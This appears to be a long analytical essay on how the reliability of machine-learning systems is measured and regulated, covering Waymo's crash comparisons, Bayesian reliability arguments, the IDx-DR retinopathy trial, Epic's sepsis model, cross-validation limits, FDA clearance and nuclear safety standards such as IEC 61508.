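Police never hear about many minor crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without this adjustment, the expected number falls from 1,024 to about 697 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The adjustment has a larger effect on Waymo's announcement in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That figure is the difference between 1,024 and 183, so it is a central estimate presented as a minimum. Without the adjustment, the difference would be about 514. The figures for serious injuries and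 airbags are not adjusted in this way, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its service's effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It has a better answer to the objection that its cars are simply newer. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models.

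The benchmark accounts for location but not time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow. Some Waymo cars drive empty between rides, with nobody inside to be hurt. This can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, because the airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

The result also depends on the mix of cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the rates for human drivers are 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. If Waymo moved more of its cars to Los Angeles, the overall reduction would be smaller even if the cars drove exactly as before.

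Waymo argues that its comparison has enough data, since enlarging the human sample beyond 100 million miles hardly narrows the interval. This is true of random error, but the objections concern systematic errors, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. Still, the estimated human rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference in injury crashes, and none of these objections plausibly implies an error that large. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets. How they compare with a sober, careful driver in a modern car is much less certain.

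### Adding prior belief to clean miles

A developer knows more about a car than its crash count, for example from simulations and from experience with earlier designs. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with the results of testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer whose initial belief about the failure rate follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

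((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system will run for another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without failure, reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of 1,000 more, and a 50% chance of a billion more requires a billion failure-free hours already observed.

A strong prior belief can reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one of their examples, the aim is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the testers can run only 1,000 hours of tests. If a is 1, the test raises the median from b to b + 1,000 hours, so the observer has to believe in a median of 999,000 hours before the test begins.

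The choice of a whole distribution is also hard to defend to a regulator. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only one or two beliefs and then assumes the least favourable distribution that is consistent with them. Suppose the claim is that a car's death rate is at most p, and the assessor has a confidence of θ that it meets a stricter goal, ε. In the worst case, the cars that meet the goal only just meet it, and all the others have a rate just above p, where a clean record is least able to expose them. After n miles without a death, confidence in the claim is at least

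θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε one tenth of it. An assessor who is initially 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 76 million clean miles to be 95% confident of the claim. With 80% initial confidence, it takes 159 million miles. With 50%, it takes 300 million, slightly more than the 275 million needed without any prior belief, so a modest belief does not reduce the miles needed under the least favourable assumptions.

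The stricter goal is essential because, if the assessor's only belief concerns p itself, ε equals p and the formula gives θ for every n, so no amount of driving without a death raises the guaranteed confidence. If a death occurs during the test, the least favourable assumption is that every car that meets the goal has a rate of zero. The death rules out a rate of zero, so the guaranteed confidence is zero unless the assessor adds a belief about how low the rate could realistically be.

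The prior belief has to come from evidence other than the miles in the calculation, or those miles are counted twice. Littlewood and Strigini consider using the record of a company's earlier products. If all n of them met the goal, and the assessor started with no opinion of the company, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify the 90% in the example. But showing that even one earlier car had a tenth of the human death rate would take about 2.75 billion miles without a death. The earlier products must also be similar to the new one, and they note that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity for software.

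### What an update does to the record

All these calculations assume one unchanged system, but Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software and hardware versions. It argues that smaller groups would give less precise results, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers also pool data from different manufacturers' cars when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but it doesn't settle whether the next version will reduce them.

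Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that regaining confidence seems to require running the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A regulator could discard all the old miles at every update, but most of the software stays the same. Keeping all of them assumes that the update did no harm. The old miles can support the new version only as far as there is evidence about the change. If engineers are 95% sure that an update didn't raise the death rate, no number of old miles can by itself guarantee more than 95% confidence in the new version.

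How much we can learn from a new version's own driving depends on which outcome we measure. Suppose the version drives 30 million miles before the next one replaces it. At the human rate, it would have about 113 injury crashes and 6 serious ones, so a large improvement in either would show up. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, however, only 0.3 deaths would be expected, so even a car no safer than a human driver would probably have none. The crash data also come too late to help decide whether to release that version, so Waymo tests each version against acceptance criteria before release and makes a safety case for it. It uses the crash data afterwards to check that this process works.

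### An argument about a pedestrian detector

The evidence gathered before release has to cover the network that recognises pedestrians. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues examine how much a good test result for such a network contributes to a safety case. They first state the requirement as a contract under which the network provides certain guarantees, with at least a given probability, for inputs that satisfy listed assumptions. It might guarantee, for example, that it detects a person even when a given percentage of the body is hidden. A test score counts as evidence only if reaching the target score implies that the contract holds.

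This implication needs its own justification, which Burton and colleagues call a confidence argument. The developer has to show that the test images could reveal the relevant faults and represent the inputs in use, that the score tracks real performance, and that the result extends to causes of failure nobody has thought of. Other parts of the safety case need similar support, including the training data and the assumptions about where the car will drive.

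To see whether an ordinary test set could reveal faults with partly hidden pedestrians, they trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs. They looked for feature maps, the image-like outputs of a network's layers, that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich. One feature map responded to the lower body in 85% of cases before the masking and 5% after. In the ten maps they list, the rate fell from at least 80% to at most 25%.

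So parts of the network rely on legs. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed this cause, and a test set with few people standing behind parked cars might not have revealed any problem. Developers can use the finding to decide which images to collect next. It doesn't show how often the network misses people whose legs are hidden, because Burton and colleagues measured internal responses in maps they had selected for sensitivity to legs. Other parts of the network may still recognise a head and shoulders.

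A confidence argument helps find gaps in the evidence but gives no error rate. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) reports that the industry has no consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical system. Some researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument, but the calculation needs a confidence value for each part, and these values are partly subjective. The paper recommends combining measurements with qualitative argument and revising both after the system goes into use.

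### UL 4600 and the UN rules

Standards bodies have taken a similar approach. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. The developer must write a safety case that addresses a long list of hazards and topics, including machine learning, and an independent assessor must review it. After release, the developer must monitor indicators that would show if an assumption in the case was wrong. The standard doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. This approach suits a technology with no agreed tests, but it also lets two companies comply while accepting different levels of risk.

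The United Nations rules are binding in the countries that apply them, which include Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 up to 130 km/h. The manufacturer submits its safety analysis, and the authority audits it and tests the car. The UN forum for vehicle regulations set June 2026 as its target for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving systems. That regulation would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports on performance in use.

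Regulation No. 157 requires the system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, and no public crash statistics exist for competent and careful drivers as a group. The manufacturer has to make the comparison one situation at a time, for example by calculating whether an alert person with a given reaction time could have braked for a car that cut in. The result depends on whether the chosen situations include the ones that cause crashes.

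## Medical prediction models: trials, cross-validation and failure in new hospitals

Medical screening software is easier to test than driving software because the diseases it looks for are far more common than fatal crashes. Diabetes often damages the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and perhaps one in five patients at a first check needs to see a specialist. So a few hundred patients are enough to show how often a program misses the disease.

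### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR, from the Iowa company IDx (later Digital Diagnostics), examines photographs of the retina, mostly with neural networks, and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. No doctor checks the images, and in 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision.

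Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the program after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three experienced readers graded these by majority vote without seeing the program's output. Because IDx paid for the trial, an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

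The trial measured the program's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. The protocol required both to be reliably above limits set in advance.

| | Limit to rule out | Planned target | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

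Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded both targets. The whole interval for specificity is above its target, but the interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so only the estimate is above the target. The trial therefore rules out a sensitivity of 75% but not one of 85%.

These figures come from 819 participants, 198 of whom had the disease. The program found 173 of those 198. It couldn't get a usable picture from another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. If those ten count as misses, sensitivity drops to 83%. A further 40 people had no complete reference grading, and Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that sensitivity would be 80.7% if the program had been wrong about all of them.

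To get enough cases, the practices also recruited 319 people because they had high blood sugar, and about half of the 198 cases came from this group. The program detected every case in the more severe grades of retinopathy, so its sensitivity could be lower in a clinic where most cases are milder. Of the 500 analysed participants who were not selected for high blood sugar, 97 had the disease. At that rate, about 69% of the patients the program flags would have the disease, as would about 3% of those it clears.

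### Why the FDA needed no theory of the network

A locked program is a fixed function, so the binomial count from the first section applies to it whatever its weights are. The trial also met the other conditions for a performance claim unusually well. The participants resembled the patients for whom IDx wanted to sell the program, and the camera operators resembled the staff who would use it. The trial measured missed cases, which are close to the actual harm. Its results could also be roughly compared with human performance, since ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in three earlier studies.

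The authorisation is correspondingly narrow, covering only adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It doesn't cover other eye diseases, and the program did not flag 6 of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. A patient who assumes that a clear result rules out other eye diseases could be worse off than if they had not been tested.

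In a laboratory test on a standard collection of images, an almost identical version of the program had reached a sensitivity of 97%, higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the trial's use of better images for its reference grading, less experienced photographers, and a less selected group of patients.

A model's measured performance can depend on how the correct answer is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* of retinopathy, a review, describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded the same patients' images on two recognised scales. The sensitivity of IDx-DR, an AI tool for detecting retinopathy, was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other.

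### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve and keeps the weights small, so the opacity of neural networks does not explain its later failure in new hospitals.

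*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64), while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

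At the alert level used in the study, the model raised an alert in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

The Michigan result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or hospital stays and found an average AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports individual results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

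Chance can't explain a gap this large in samples this big. Epic disputed the Michigan study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers granted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

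Another likely cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Raising the model's estimate at that point can improve its score, but the doctor learns nothing new from the alert.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and each hospital adjusts it to its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

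| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. But a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss a very different share of cases, because the threshold that catches 60% of cases ranges from 14 to 37 across sites.

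On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and left out anyone who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

The test may also have overstated the model's performance in a way that a trial of IDx-DR could not. The study counted a patient as having suspected sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. A false alarm can therefore lead to the orders that make it count as correct. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

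If the four AUCs were a random sample from a normal distribution, the prediction interval for linear models would put a fifth hospital's AUC between 0.71 and slightly above the maximum possible value of 1. With more than 200,000 visits, the study measured the model's accuracy precisely at these four systems, but it has a sample of only four for predicting accuracy at a new hospital. Each site had also adjusted the model, so the study tested four different models and is partly a test of Epic's training procedure.

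By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 still used the old one. Neither study was designed to test whether either version saves lives.

### Models with equal test scores

A model can do well in one hospital by relying on features that mean something else in another. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that the test score may not determine which features a model relies on, a problem they called underspecification. Many different models fit the training data and the test set equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on incidental details of the training, such as the random starting weights.

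One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others at the outset, and γ the rate at which infected people recover. The number of infections at first grows in proportion to

e^((β − γ)t)

so early data reveal only the difference between the two rates. Rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per day fit the first weeks as well as rates of 0.6 and 0.5. In the first case the disease eventually infects 80% of the population, and in the second 31%. Holding back some of the early data as a test set would not help to choose between them.

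D'Amour and colleagues trained a well-known image network 50 times, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, all 50 copies were right about 76% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the copies. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was more than 2 points. They found the same pattern in networks that detect diabetic retinopathy. Those networks were almost equally accurate on images from the types of camera in the training data, but their accuracy differed much more on images from a type absent from that data.

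They also trained copies of a network to predict kidney injury from hospital records, then shifted the recorded times of laboratory tests. The shift changed some predictions, and by different amounts in different copies. The time of a test depends on the hospital's routine as well as the patient's health, and another hospital's routine may differ.

IDx-DR's trial used one model of camera, and its results apply to the locked copy of the program with that camera. A retrained copy could match those results exactly and still do worse with a different camera.

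The problem is more serious in some settings than in others. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that those with higher scores on the usual test set nearly always did better on new data too. The relation was weaker in a few cases, including images of tissue from different hospitals. Developers can test several copies of a model under changed conditions and keep one that performs well, but this protects only against the changes they think to test.

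### Cross-validation

Many medical studies have too few patients to reserve some only for testing, so they use cross-validation. The analyst divides the patients into K groups, called folds, with K usually five or ten. The analyst trains the model on all folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. The cross-validation estimate is the average error over all rounds.

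The binomial formula assumes one independent test per patient, and cross-validation violates that assumption. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their patients, and one unusual patient affects nine of the ten models. Each test fold is also part of the training data in every other round.

Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet worked out the consequences in 2004. Suppose there are n patients in folds of size m. Let σ² be the variance of the error on one patient, w the covariance between errors in the same fold, and b the covariance between errors in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is then

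(σ² + (m − 1)w + (n − m)b) / n

They proved that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of this variance from a single run for every possible population. The errors provide three useful averages: the average squared error, the average product of two errors in the same fold, and the average product of two errors in different folds. Their expected values are σ² + μ², w + μ² and b + μ², where μ is the true average error. To get the variance, an analyst has to weight them by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, so the result is too large by μ² on average. The analyst can't subtract μ² because a single run provides only one estimate of μ, and the square of that estimate is too large, on average, by the same variance the analyst is trying to estimate.

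The theorem doesn't rule out useful intervals under extra assumptions. Pierre Bayle and colleagues derived some in 2020 for sufficiently stable algorithms.

There is also some doubt about what cross-validation estimates. After cross-validation, the analyst usually trains a final model on all the patients, and none of the rounds has tested that model. Stephen Bates, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that, for linear regression, the cross-validation estimate is closer to the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population than to the error of the final model. The estimate is therefore mainly evidence about the algorithm, in the sense used in the section on conformal prediction. If two teams draw different samples and one gets a lower estimate, that team has almost no reason to think its model is better.

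They also found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. They proposed nested cross-validation, which runs further cross-validations inside the training data to estimate how far the error estimates are from the true error. In their experiments, the resulting intervals contained the true error at a rate much closer to the intended one, but the method requires training many more models.

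None of these methods would have revealed the first Epic model's problems to a hospital. If the analyst assigns patients to folds at random, each fold contains patients from the same hospitals as the training data. Leaving out a whole hospital in each round is a better test, but the number of hospitals then limits the conclusions.

### Upper limits on the risk

Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, proposes that researchers report an upper limit on the risk instead of a cross-validation score. The method starts from the gap Δ between a model's risk and its error on the sample. The analyst assumes that the average of e^(λΔ) is at most e^(g(λ)) for some known function g. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with a probability of at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

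risk ≤ sample error + (g(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

The analyst then uses the λ that gives the lowest limit. The function g, and so the limit, depends on what the analyst assumes about the data. For n independent cases and a model fixed in advance, the added margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). At 95% confidence, this is 17 percentage points for 50 cases and 1.7 for 5,000.

For cross-validation, the margin depends on how strongly the gaps in different folds are correlated. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K times the variance of one gap. The K folds are therefore worth

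K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five folds are worth 1.7 and ten are worth 1.8, and no number of folds is worth more than 2. (The paper's abstract has K² in the numerator. This must be a slip, since ten uncorrelated folds would then be worth a hundred. The derivation and the conclusion both have K.)

Gorriz tested several limits on artificial data with two inputs, using logistic regression and five-fold cross-validation. The true risk was about 23% with 50 cases and 22% with 5,000.

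| Treatment of the dependence between folds | Average limit, 50 cases | Average limit, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 39.5% | 23.9% |
| Any dependence allowed | 60.9% | 26.1% |
| Estimated, with a safety margin for the estimate | 100% | 100% |

The second limit has the same margin as a single fold, which holds 10 of the 50 cases. This margin is wide for a small study but usable for a large one. The third limit is uninformative at every sample size because its safety margin for the unknown correlations is so large. Gorriz relates this difficulty to Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem. A researcher with a single data set can't calculate the correlations from the fold scores.

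Gorriz also used brain scans of 376 people, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. A neural network reduced each scan to eight numbers, and a logistic regression predicted the diagnosis from them. Using all eight numbers, the regression misclassified 27.7% of the 282 people in the training data and 28.7% of the 94 people held back. A PAC-Bayes upper limit on the error rate, like the one discussed for the runway network, was 53%, which is higher than the 50% expected from guessing. The limit was below 50% when the regression used any one of the eight numbers alone, because the penalty for complexity is smaller for a simpler model.

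Gorriz used the 94 people held back only as a check, but this small test set gives a much better limit than the theory does. The finished classifier got 27 of the 94 wrong, which gives a binomial 95% upper limit of about 37% on its error rate.

Gorriz acknowledges the paper's limits. Some of its simplest formulas assume a model fixed in advance, but the experiments apply them to models trained on the same data, so their good coverage is observed in simulations but not guaranteed. Every classifier in the experiments is a logistic regression. The paper also leaves out distribution shift, which is likely to be the main concern for a new hospital.

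### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, an AI device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market can use the 510(k) process. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process, as IDx-DR did. The highest-risk devices need full premarket approval. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices passed 1,200 in mid-2025, and more than nine in ten came through 510(k).

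Draft guidance from January 2025 sets out the evidence the agency would like to see beforehand. Developers should describe their training and test data and keep the two separate, preferably by taking them from different hospitals. They should explain how they established the right answers, and report performance with confidence intervals, overall and for relevant groups of patients. The guidance is not binding and sets no general limit on the error rate.

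Some types of device are subject to specific binding rules. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a category called retinal diagnostic software, in the middle of three risk classes. Every later product in this category must meet its special controls, which include clinical performance data, training for the people who take the pictures and, according to the text reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, software testing based on a thorough hazard analysis.

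Retraining a model used to require a new application whenever it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, a developer can submit a plan for future changes with the original application. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can release those versions without a new application. This is a sensible way to handle updates, provided that the developer has fresh test cases for each version.

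After release, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. This system works when a pump stops, but a model can miss a case of sepsis without visibly malfunctioning, and the hospital may never connect the patient's death with the missing alert. The FDA can order further studies, but for most AI devices manufacturers have no general duty to measure accuracy in use. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how such monitoring might work.

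The first Epic model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors if they can review the basis of its advice, much as regulators relied on the doctor in MYCIN's day. In 2022 the FDA said that software that raises sepsis alarms is a medical device. In April 2024 it authorised the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, made by the company Prenosis.

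### Clearance by similarity

IDx-DR's authorisation also made it a predicate, so later products can claim equivalence to it under the 510(k) process, as BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted at the time. Critics of the process object that equivalence is a weak substitute for evidence of benefit. In 2011 a US Institute of Medicine committee concluded that 510(k) could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it.

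The published evidence for AI devices was often limited. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 devices and found that 126 had undergone only retrospective tests, which use data collected earlier. For 93 devices, they found no record in the FDA's public documents of a test at more than one site. Some companies may have submitted more evidence than the FDA published, but hospitals can't see it when deciding whether to buy a device.

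Defenders reply that clearance rarely rests on equivalence alone, because the FDA can demand performance data from each applicant. They add that requiring a full trial for every small improvement would keep better versions from patients. The example of EyeArt, a competing retinal program, partly supports them. The FDA cleared it in 2020 with IDx-DR as its predicate, but its maker also ran its own prospective trial at several sites.

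The critics' argument is strongest for learned models. Engineers have good reason to expect two pumps with the same parts and dimensions to behave similarly. But D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks with the same purpose, design and training data can still behave differently with a new camera. Equivalence can justify using the same kind of test for both networks, but each network needs its own test results.

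Those results can come from stored data. *510(k) Summary K213037* (2022) records that Digital Diagnostics applied for clearance of a modified version of its program. According to Innolitics, the company tested the new algorithm on an existing data set instead of running a new trial. This is much cheaper and lets the company compare versions on the same patients, but it doesn't test the new version with today's staff and cameras, and a reused test set gives weaker evidence.

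## Nuclear plants and the EU AI Act: regulation without a failure probability

The FDA could judge IDx-DR by a measured error rate because the company tested it on hundreds of typical patients. Nuclear regulators rarely get data like that. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong, and in a well-run plant it may never face a serious accident. Engineers still need the system's failure probability, because they estimate how often a plant will have an accident by combining the failure probabilities of its pumps, valves, sensors and control systems.

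In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. They acknowledge that the industry has little experience with AI in safety functions, and suggest that safety may have to come from the design of the system around the AI. The paper contains principles rather than requirements.

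### What a measured error rate leaves out

The regulators' sentence is false if taken literally. If a finished network handles 3,000 independent demands without a failure, and these are a random sample of the demands it will meet in the plant, the binomial calculation puts its failure probability below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The UK regulator, ONR, already knew of such methods. The safety consultancy Adelard had advised it in *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) that reliability claims for learned systems would need statistical approaches. An appendix to the report covers conservative Bayesian inference, the method described in the section on driverless cars.

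The random sample is hard to get. Engineers can simulate accidents, as they do when they test conventional protection software, but they have to guess how often each kind will occur and how the instruments will behave. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), also written for ONR, points out that real operating data contain very few plant faults and sensor failures, although the safety function often matters most in these situations. Adelard also worries about the labour of checking test answers by hand, but this is a smaller problem for a moderate target. At 20 seconds per answer, the time it took to label a runway image, checking 3,000 answers would take about 17 hours.

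Safety engineers also need to know which other parts fail at the same time as a network. Suppose a network and a conventional backup read the same sensor, which is faulty on 1 demand in 1,000. When the sensor works, each of them fails independently on 1 demand in 1,000. When it is faulty, the network fails half the time and the backup always fails. In separate tests, the network would fail on about 0.15% of demands and the backup on 0.2%. Multiplying these rates gives 3 joint failures per million demands, but the true figure is about 500. Learned systems are likely to have this kind of dependence because, as Adelard notes, they tend to behave unexpectedly on inputs that are rare in the training data, and a failure elsewhere in the plant can produce such inputs.

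For some tasks, nobody can say exactly what a failure is. Developers often choose machine learning because they cannot write down the right output for every input. A system that plans a series of actions may begin with a step that looks wrong to an operator but turns out to be the best one. Without a rule for deciding such cases, nobody can count the failures. If the system keeps learning after installation, earlier test results soon stop applying to it.

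Adelard's other objection to testing is less convincing. Engineers test conventional software mainly at the edges of its input ranges, because they can predict how it behaves in between. A network may fail at a point between two tests it passed, so no practical number of tests can show that it has no faults. But estimating a failure rate from random demands doesn't require predictable behaviour between tests, because the estimate weights each faulty region by how often demands fall into it. The three regulators write that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of their safety. This is right for very low failure rates and for conditions nobody can sample, but too strong for a moderate failure-rate target in a well-sampled domain.

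### The British two-part justification

Even for conventional software, the UK regulator expects a justification with two "legs" rather than a failure count alone. The first, production excellence, shows that the developers followed accepted standards, ran a modern quality management system and tested every function. The second consists of independent confidence-building measures, in which a separate team examines the finished software, how the developers produced it and the test programme.

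If a specification requires a valve to close when the pressure exceeds 150 bar, a reviewer can find this requirement in the design and then in the code, and a tester can try 149, 150 and 151 bar. At each stage of development, people can check for mistakes from the stage before. If they find one, they can correct a few lines and show that the rest of the program hasn't changed.

Adelard explains that a trained network's real specification is its training data, so the network contains no line of code for the valve. Reviewers therefore catch fewer mistakes, and the developer has to retrain the network and repeat all the tests to correct one. There is also little agreement on what a good process is, because methods differ between projects and change quickly.

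The second leg weakens for similar reasons. An independent team can still analyse the code that runs the network and prove, for example, that it will never crash. But to check the trained model, the team usually has to rely on tests of inputs and outputs. If its test data come from the same source as the developer's, both teams can miss the same gap, and the two legs no longer give independent support.

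Part of the problem is older than machine learning. In ONR's 2021 report, Adelard finds that there are no theories connecting the assurance techniques used for "smart devices", industrial instruments with built-in software, to the properties of the finished system. A tool may prove that a program never divides by zero, and a reviewer may approve its design, but no theory converts these results into a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The experts who write standards rely instead on their experience of earlier systems, and they don't always record their reasons in the standards.

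The UK rules have the same weakness. Adelard found three plausible readings of how the two legs relate. Each leg might be sufficient by itself, the second might concentrate on weak points in the first, or the first might cover the production process and the second the product's fitness for use. Without knowing how much each technique contributes to reliability, an assessor cannot determine what would compensate for one that doesn't work on a network.

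Conventional software therefore has a longer track record, but there is no complete theory of its reliability either. Adelard writes at one point that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, but concludes more carefully that nobody can show that it does. The arguments support only the second claim, since a network could be very reliable without anyone being able to prove it.

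### The failure targets of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, does set numerical targets. It has four safety integrity levels, with one scale for functions that act at most about once a year and another for those that act more often or continuously. The table gives the upper limit for each level. The numbers of failure-free demands and hours come from the binomial and constant-rate formulas at 95% confidence, not from the standard.

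| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

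If engineers could draw 30,000 realistic demands, they could test whether a function that rarely acts meets even the highest level. For continuous control, ordinary operating experience can demonstrate only the lowest level.

The standard doesn't normally ask software developers for such tests. Engineers calculate a failure probability for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random. Software faults are design mistakes, so the standard lists development techniques for each level, with stricter requirements at higher levels. A program qualifies for level 3 based on how it was developed, without anyone having measured a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Adelard found the same gap in the UK rules.

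The current edition dates from 2010 and contains little about AI. One table lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at levels 2 to 4, with no recommendation for or against it at level 1. This entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults while a system is running, although people sometimes cite it as a ban on neural networks.

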